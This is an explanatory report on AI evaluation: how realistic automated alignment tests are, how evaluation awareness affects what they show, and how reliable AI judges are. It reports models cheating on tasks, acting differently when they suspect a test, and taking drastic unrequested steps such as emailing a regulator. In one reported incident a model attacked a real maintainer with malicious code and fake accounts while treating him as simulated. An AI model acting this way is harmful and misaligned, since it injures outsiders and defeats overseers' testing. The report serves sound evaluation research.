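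The AI judge that decides what counts as realistic here also misjudges real conversations. When Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts one at a time, it sometimes confidently labelled genuine coding sessions as tests. When they had it compare real transcripts with each other, it ranked requests for harmful help as the least realistic and coding sessions as the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed a weaker form of this bias. Because real conversations about harm are judged more realistic than ordinary coding sessions less than 50% of the time, a test about harm can't be expected to reach 50% against those sessions either.

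This makes the shutdown result harder to interpret. If Claude would mistake a real shutdown for a test, it might behave the same way in both, and the test would be informative despite its low win rate. The test's value depends on whether the target can tell it from the real situation it imitates, which is hard to check because real examples of extreme situations are hard to find.

The win rate also depends on how perceptive the judge is. Ahlqvist and colleagues used a copy of each target as the judge. In one set of tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, mistook the test for the real conversation in 66% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 3%. Yet Haiku 4.5 voiced slightly more suspicion during the tests, averaging 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for Opus 4.7. The two measures therefore rank the two models in opposite orders on awareness of being tested.

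### Spending more computation on realism

Ahlqvist and colleagues published two further ways of making tests realistic in September 2026. In *critique refinement*, the interrogator drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the target suggests how to make the draft look more like real use. The interrogator rewrites the draft, and a copy of the target picks the more realistic of the two versions. In the main experiments, four drafts each went through two rounds of this and were then compared in a knockout, with the winner sent to the target. The whole procedure was repeated at every turn.

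The other method, DISH, is for coding agents. It runs the target inside the software that developers use with it, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages going in and out. The target sees the real system prompt and tools, but the interrogator still invents what happens.

These are the realism win rates, with 149 of Petri's seed instructions for critique refinement and a separate set of 24 coding instructions for DISH:

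| Target | Standard Petri | Critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding | DISH, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped with all four targets, but the gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave the best rate for every target in the coding tests, though for GPT-5.5 that rate was only 9%. In the general tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could pick out the test in more than nine pairs out of ten even after all the extra computation.

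Extreme scenarios are only part of the explanation. Ahlqvist and colleagues also began tests with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each test with the session it came from, which had the same task. Neither method alone reached 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8, so the simulated surroundings still made the tests recognizable.

Critique refinement takes extra computation, and as it made an interrogator's messages more realistic, they strayed further from the seed instruction. For GPT-5.5, the average score for keeping to the instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The method also lets a copy of the target help write the target's test. The copy could in principle help the target pass by steering the interrogator towards harmless questions, although Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

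Another approach is to take a real conversation and have the new model write the next reply. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which this brought evaluation awareness close to its level in ordinary traffic. Such a test can only start from situations users have already produced, which limits its use for studying rare or future dangers.

### Whether realism changes the behaviour

If awareness of being tested were holding back misbehaviour, a more realistic test should reveal more of it. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when they made their debugging tasks more realistic. This might mean that awareness had little effect on cheating, but the judge could still identify about two thirds of the more realistic versions as tests. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain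 that it is, or isn't, in a test. In that case, making it fairly suspicious instead of very suspicious would not change its behaviour.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that, with critique refinement, the score for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The realistic tests were longer, more gradual and less blatant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests in the standard tests, but in the realistic ones it went along with harm embedded in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the standard tests was mostly drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when someone had bluntly ordered it to stand down and it had no person to turn to. The realistic tests didn't put it in that position, and it raised its concerns with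 the people it was working for instead.

The targets may therefore have been reacting to a different situation rather than a more convincing one. The same doubt applies to the codebase that lowered reward-hacking scores for Slater and colleagues. To isolate the effect of awareness, a researcher would have to change what the target believes about the test and nothing else, but making a scenario more realistic usually changes other things too.

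### From no misbehaviour to a safe model

Suppose a company runs 300 test conversations and sees no misbehaviour. If the conversations are independent and representative, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by 300). But suppose the target recognised 270 of them as tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. Only the other 30 conversations show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the limit for those situations rises to about 10%. The company doesn't know how many tests the target recognised, so it doesn't know which limit applies.

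More conversations of the same kind would not solve this, because if the target recognises all of them as tests, clean transcripts show only how it behaves in tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of the dangers its models pose, argues in part that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the company's alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also makes two arguments that depend less on good behaviour in tests. It argues that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company now rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low".

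METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Their review was relatively light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

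So METR's reviewers accepted the conclusion while giving little weight to the evidence from good behaviour. This is reasonable, but it gives less reassurance about later models, because capabilities can grow without alignment improving.

### The replay of an attack on a real person

Three days after METR's review, UK AISI published an investigation that showed the problem unusually clearly, because the misbehaviour had already happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, the institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst, the model submitted malicious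 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model had really mistaken the maintainer for a simulated character. During a long task, a model works from a summary of its work so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with a version of Petri simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

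With about four such additions, Claude Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with sixteen additions it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asking a model what it believes is therefore a poor way to find out what it will do.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found, in this model and others, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They believe Claude Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue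 with the task. If so, some statements that "this is a simulation" are excuses, and a judge that counts them as awareness will sometimes overcount, so even the lower bound may be too high.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 tried it far less often than Mythos 5 did, with rates of 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

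The lower attack rates may reflect a great improvement in alignment, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Claude Mythos 5 had considered this in only 2% of runs, and when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. In the replay of the July incident, models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains the change.

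GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but in its reasoning it held back mainly because the attack faced practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model can therefore score 0% because it won't attack or because it can't see how to. OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, as one would expect if limited capability had been holding GPT-5.5 back.

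GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often on the real internet than in the test, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Both the model and the people running the test can be wrong about that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

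Good behaviour is harder to use as evidence, because its value depends on how much awareness of the test contributed to it. Anthropic has begun to look for this inside the model. An investigator examines the target's internal state with interpretability tools, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. The score reached the threshold in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of what the awareness changed, or by how much. In those 43% of transcripts, awareness could mostly have led to small additions to answers that would have been fine anyway, or it could have caused some refusals that a real user would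 not have received.

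## How far a judge's scores agree with people's

The 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes from counting an AI judge's verdicts, as do most of the rates in such tests. To check whether a judge reads transcripts correctly, researchers usually have people score some of the same transcripts and compare the results. How good the judge looks depends heavily on how they calculate agreement.

### Raw agreement, kappa and test-retest reliability

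*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same label. Suppose a person reads 100 café conversations and flags 5 as sycophantic. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the person on the other 95, so its raw agreement is 95%, even though it missed all 5 that the person flagged. This is a serious problem in safety testing, where the behaviour being tested for is often rare.

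*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what would be expected by chance. If each rater uses each of two labels half the time, they agree by chance half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. Suppose instead that a person flags five of 100 conversations. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the person on 95% of them, but chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. A judge that flags five conversations, two of which the person also flagged, has a lower raw agreement of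 94% but a higher kappa of 0.37.

*Test-retest reliability* is how closely a judge agrees with itself when it reads the same material again under the same conditions.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers on three sets of paired answers. They collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. The MT-Bench set included 2,391 comparisons that people had judged. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, in which one answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better.

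These are the kappas for five of the judges, with each one's rank among the 21:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18th) | 0.289 (19th) | 0.616 (21st) |

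Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Part of the drop is due to how close the MT-Bench scores are. All 21 judges have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, so a small difference can move a judge several places. But Llama also did poorly on JudgeBench in absolute terms, picking the correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50% for random guessing. Predicting which answer people will prefer is evidently a different skill from identifying the correct one, and a researcher who tested Llama only on MT-Bench would have missed this weakness.

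Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even. Some of these judges might do better with full reasoning, especially on JudgeBench.

### Why the gap between agreement and kappa is so large

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. People could label each comparison as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. If the three labels were equally common, two raters would agree by chance a third of the time.

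The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. If chance agreement is one third, a raw agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77. To get 0.511, chance agreement would have to be

(0.849 − 0.511) ÷ (1 − 0.511) ≈ 0.69

Balanced labels can't produce chance agreement of about 0.69, since they give 0.33 with three labels and 0.50 with two. With two labels, both raters would have to favor the same one, each using it about 81% of the time.

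The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues say that their raw agreement excludes every comparison that people called a tie. They mention no such exclusion for kappa, and they describe its labels as A, B and tie. If kappa includes ties and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67%. This is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties included; their figure without ties was also 85%. Results from RewardBench, which has no ties, support the same explanation. Claude Sonnet 4's raw agreement there was 0.944, which should give a kappa of 0.888 if the two labels are balanced, and the reported kappa is 0.886.

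Gemini's 85% agreement leaves out ties, while its kappa of 0.511 includes them. About half of the 34-point gap between the two figures probably comes from this difference, and the other half from kappa's correction for chance. When people preferred one answer, Gemini usually picked the same one, and its kappa on those comparisons alone would be about 0.70. It did much worse when it also had to recognise ties. That may matter little to someone choosing between two very different models, but it matters when the models are close, because many of their answers will be equally good.

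Disagreement between the human labelers also limits how high kappa can go. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, pairs of people agreed 63% of the time when ties were included, which is a kappa of about 0.44. The 2026 judges all have kappas within about 0.07 of that, so MT-Bench may be unable to show whether one strong judge is better than another.

### Repeating a verdict

Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts three to five times, at the setting that makes a model's output least random. Average test-retest reliability on MT-Bench was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992. It also had the strongest preference for one position, choosing the answer in that position about 69% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

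Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a smaller preference of the same kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable, at 0.977, and had little preference for either position.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps less than one might expect, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this on deliberately misleading comparisons in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. A small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Repeated votes from Qwen3 models were so strongly correlated (0.94 to 0.97) that five votes contained little more information than one. Combining votes from different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

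### Bloom's judge and 40 transcripts

Judging which of two answers is better is a different task from judging whether a long conversation contains sabotage or flattery. Gupta and colleagues checked agreement on the second task more directly for Bloom, the tool that measures a single chosen behaviour. After settling on the judge's instructions, they scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and had 11 models score the same transcripts.

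Gupta and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the transcripts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which they note is probably part of why the two came closest. A company that uses another model as the judge, with the same instructions, can't assume it will agree with people as well.

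Forty transcripts are enough to show that Opus 4.1 tracks these people's scores well overall. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. But the study has only three or four transcripts per behaviour, so it gives almost no evidence of how well the judge recognises sycophancy in particular. It is also too small to rule out a substantial rate of missed cases. If 10 of the 40 transcripts contained the behaviour and the judge caught all 10, it could still miss up to 26% of such cases in general.

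Rank correlation also ignores how strict the judge is. Suppose people give four transcripts scores of 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the judge gives them 4, 6, 7 and 8. The rank correlation is perfect. But if a score of 7 or higher counts as showing the behaviour, as in Bloom's published results, the people found no cases and the judge found two. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently on the low and high groups. The few large disagreements showed no systematic pattern and came from things like jargon-heavy transcripts and borderline behaviour.

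Judges that agree with human marks to a similar degree can still differ greatly in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Anyone using a pass mark would therefore have got very different results depending on the judge. Averaging repeated marks made each judge's score more stable but did not remove its bias. An elicitation rate depends on a threshold just as a pass rate does, so differences in strictness could also affect results when judges score transcripts.

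Gupta and colleagues also had several judges score each transcript five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly on tests of self-preservation and of whether a model's stated reasoning was faithful. This makes a single GPT-5 verdict less dependable, especially near the threshold, but it does not show that GPT-5 is wrong more often.

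### When people disagree with each other

When the target model drops the subject of Dana's rent, one reader may think it gave in, while another may think it had made its point and was right not to press it. Several tests of how models handle disagreement have run into this problem of readers interpreting the same behavior differently.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) examines whether models abandon their positions under pressure. Two people labelled the same 30 responses with a kappa of only 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. Most disagreements were about partial capitulation. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a similar study that used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people.

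Both studies attribute much of the disagreement to the difficulty of the labels rather than to a particular fault in the judge. This is plausible, but matching a human rater is a weak result when human raters often disagree. Suppose each item has one correct label out of two equally common ones, and raters make mistakes independently. If two equally accurate people have a kappa of 0.54, each is wrong about 13% of the time. A perfect judge would have a kappa of about 0.73 with either person, while a judge with a kappa of 0.52 would be wrong about 15% of the time. That judge would be about as accurate as one person, which may not be accurate enough if the company wants to report a rate of 2%.

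People agree more when the question is narrower. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether a response committed one specific violation in a rubric. Pairs of them agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with them about as well. A more specific rubric is often better, but it can raise agreement just by leaving out the hard cases. If the café rubric failed a target only for explicitly saying the rent doesn't matter, almost everyone would agree on the label for Dana's conversation, but a target that let her go to the bank with the wrong budget would pass.

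Some cases may have no single correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what happens when researchers force raters to choose one anyway. Suppose 100 people read Dana's conversation. Sixty think that only "not sycophantic" is reasonable, and forty think that either label is. If those forty choose at random, about 20 people will label it sycophantic. If they tend to give the target the benefit of the doubt, perhaps four will. The same opinions can therefore produce quite different numbers of "sycophantic" labels, and a majority vote hides the difference because the result is "not sycophantic" either way.

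When more than one label is reasonable, a judge can look inaccurate because it picks a different label from the human raters, even if it identifies the same options as reasonable, or look accurate because it happens to pick the same one. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. They tested this with five commercial models as judges of whether text was toxic, a question on which reasonable people often differ. The judge chosen by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels.

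### Reliability of the judge or of the material

Agreement with people combines two things, namely whether the judge scores steadily and whether it looks for the same qualities as they do. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to separate them using a method from educational testing. In their model, the probability that a judge gives an answer a score of at least *k* is

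P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*)))

where θ is the answer's underlying quality, β*ₖ* is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of scoring it *k* or higher, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes answers around that point. Choi and colleagues gave seven judges the same answers with slightly different instructions, adding typos or line breaks or replacing a few words with synonyms. They let α and β vary with the wording but kept each answer's θ the same, so that they could tell changes in the judge from differences between answers.

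None of the seven judges met Choi and colleagues' standard of consistency on every criterion. GPT-4o met it for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries, but not for their coherence. Better instructions often improved consistency. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, its variation across wordings was 0.28 on a measure where the researchers wanted less than 0.1. More detailed instructions reduced this to 0.10, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.01.

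Their second requirement is more doubtful. They calculate a reliability coefficient,

ρ = variance in quality ÷ (variance in quality + error variance)

and treat a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unfit to judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that such a figure depends on how varied the answers are. If the error variance is 1, ρ is 0.8 for a set of answers whose quality has a variance of 4, and 0.5 for a more uniform set with a variance of 1. The judge is equally precise in both cases. A company that succeeded in making all its model's answers similarly honest could see its judge's reliability fall for that reason alone.

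Zhu demonstrated the problem with a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same as Haiku, so the 0.5223 alone is not evidence that Haiku judged poorly. In simulations with the error rate held constant, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only the answers.

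Comparing Haiku 4.5's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. It got 4.7% of verdicts wrong, nearly always by crediting a point that the answer had left out. It credited 10.4% of missing points but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so a researcher would know which items to rewrite.

### Replacing the judge

Suppose a company carefully checks its judge's scores against people's, then a year later tests a new model with a newer judge. If the old model had a sycophancy rate of 30% and the new one has 18%, the difference could come from the change in model or the change in judge.

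Newer or larger judges are not reliably better. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax models on four sets of human-labelled material. Going from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size clearly improved accuracy on two of the sets, but no other step to the next size or version made a statistically reliable difference. No judge was best on all four sets. The best judge on one set scored below people, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.753 against their 0.920, while the best on another scored above them, with 0.620 against 0.562.

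Replacing a judge with a better one can make new scores incomparable with old ones. *OneDayAgent* (2026), which describes a system for long autonomous tasks, scored a run in March with Gemini 3 Pro. By July the developers no longer had access to that model, so they scored the same run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the result fell from 80.39% to 77.27%. The lower score may well be more accurate, because the new judge checked whether files existed where the old one had accepted the agent's claims, and in a few cases it recognised partial successes that the old one had missed.

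A difference in strictness would be easy to correct if it were the same for every transcript. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that it often is not. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same proposals for machine-learning research:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could reconcile the two.
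- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone reading its explanations might not have noticed.

Between 37% and 59% of the proposals that an old version ranked in the top 30% fell out of the top 30% when the new version ranked them. Some of this would have happened anyway, because rankings also change when the same version runs twice. Zhang and Yang found that, beyond this effect, changing the version added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. They also found that GPT-5.5 was clearly stricter than GPT-5.4, and that the two gave opposite pass-or-fail results for a third of the proposals.

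This result comes from judging research proposals, and the effect on transcripts could be smaller or larger. Mistral Small 3.2 did not collapse in the same way when it reviewed computer code, so a check on one kind of material doesn't show how a judge will perform on another. Zhang and Yang recommend having the old and new judges score a fixed set of examples before the switch, using about 200 readings in all. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes, the largest of which moved marks by 133 points out of 1,000.

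This kind of check shows that the judge has changed, but human labels or known answers are needed to show which version is right. The check also requires access to the old judge. Sunkavalli lost access to one of the study's 12 models halfway through, when its provider restricted it as outdated. A company that loses access to its old judge can still have the new one score its old transcripts, if it kept them.

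## What a judge responds to: wording, substance and tasks beyond its ability

Two versions of a judge can score the same text differently because they react to different things in it. Some of these, such as bullet points or the order of two answers, shouldn't affect the verdict. Researchers test for this by changing one feature of a text and running the judge again. The same method can show whether the verdict changes when the meaning does.

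### Order, length and formatting

In 2023, the order of two answers often changed a judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict 65% of the time, and an early version of Claude did so 24% of the time. The researchers also padded some answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude both rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

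Order has since become a smaller problem for most judges. Norman and colleagues showed their 21 judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculated

position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

A judge with no preference for either position scores 0, and one that always picks the same position scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and 17 of the 21 judges scored below 0.06.

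Order can still affect the verdicts of a judge with a low score. MiniMax M2.7 scored only 0.020, but it changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the answers, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B. Its changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some of them were probably random, since its verdicts were the least repeatable of any judge's on these pairs.

MT-Bench pairs are natural, in the sense that the two answers differ in many ways at once. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead constructed pairs that differ in only one respect, so that an unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. Fifty pairs present the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that chat assistants use for headings, bullet points and bold type. In another 50, one answer elaborates on the other without adding facts, and is on average 2.8 times as long. A further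 50 pair an answer with an exact copy of itself. The bias score is

bias = P(judge prefers the version with the feature) − P(judge prefers the other version)

and runs from −1 to 1. All five of the judges in this study, which ran between April and June 2025, also appear in the larger one. In the table, the two columns for natural pairs come from Norman and colleagues, and the two for constructed pairs from Soumik.

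| Judge | Position bias, natural pairs | Correlation with length, natural pairs | Preference for longer answer, constructed pairs | Preference for markdown, constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
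| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The position scores and the markdown scores are on different scales. If a judge never declares a tie, the markdown formula gives twice the value of the position formula, so Qwen 3 8B's position bias of 0.192 would become about 0.38. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown is still twice that.

When the two answers were exact copies, none of the five judges favoured either position by more than 0.04. This includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a clear position bias on natural pairs. Presumably it can detect that two copies are identical and call a tie, but is more likely to rely on position when two answers are different and about equally good.

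Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges picked it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The two readers agreed on only 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, so the judges showed a strong preference where people's choices seemed nearly arbitrary, though two readers are a small sample. Part of the judges' preference may be reasonable, because on average it was much stronger for factual questions and mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time, than for creative writing, where headings are of little use. But a company that compares an old model that writes prose with a new one that writes bullet points could still mistake the change in formatting for an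 improvement. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before the judge sees them.

Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts had almost no correlation with length on natural pairs, yet it strongly preferred padded answers on constructed ones. This could be because the judge uses length only to break near-ties. Natural answers also differ in accuracy and clarity, and those differences would usually decide the verdict, while the constructed pairs offer no reason to choose other than length. Such a bias would matter most in comparisons between closely matched models.

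The correlations on natural pairs may also be too small to be accurate. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 (1 ÷ √2391), yet the correlations for all 21 judges were below 0.011. Even a good judge's verdicts would probably correlate somewhat with length, because longer answers are sometimes more complete. The judges saw each pair in both orders, which could explain the small correlations. If the calculation compared the verdicts from both orders with the length difference from only one, a real preference would cancel out. Soumik made a related mistake in an earlier analysis, confusing the longer answer with the answer in a particular position, and correcting it changed the length results considerably.

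The constructed pairs suggest that some judges prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones, but the evidence for a preference for short answers is weak. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance, and it became +0.14 under more detailed instructions. The evidence that some judges reward padding is stronger. However, judges don't simply count words. All five chose a complete explanation over the same explanation cut to about 40% of its length at least 88% of the time.

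### Running the judge in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, which doubles the computation. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the researcher records a tie.

Soumik tested swapping on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people rose from 63.5% to 68.2%, while the other four judges gained between 0.7 and 3 percentage points, which could be chance. People had called 24% of these pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% ties before swapping and 13% after. The extra ties probably account for some of the improvement.

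Swapping, or judging each pair in both orders, lowered every judge's score on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Each LLMBar pair has one clearly better answer and one that is superficially attractive. Soumik concludes that swapping discards correct verdicts on such material and advises against it. But many of those verdicts were correct only by luck. If a judge picks the good answer in one order and the bad one in the other, a single run will be right about half the time, while swapping produces a tie, which counts as wrong. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points is what one would expect if its verdict changed with the order on about 22% of pairs. Despite the lower scores, swapping is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which verdicts to trust, because the ties show where the verdict depended on the order.

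Swapping the order of the two answers has almost no effect on the preference for markdown, since the formatting moves with the answer. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped more, reducing the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No remedy consistently reduced the preference for longer answers.

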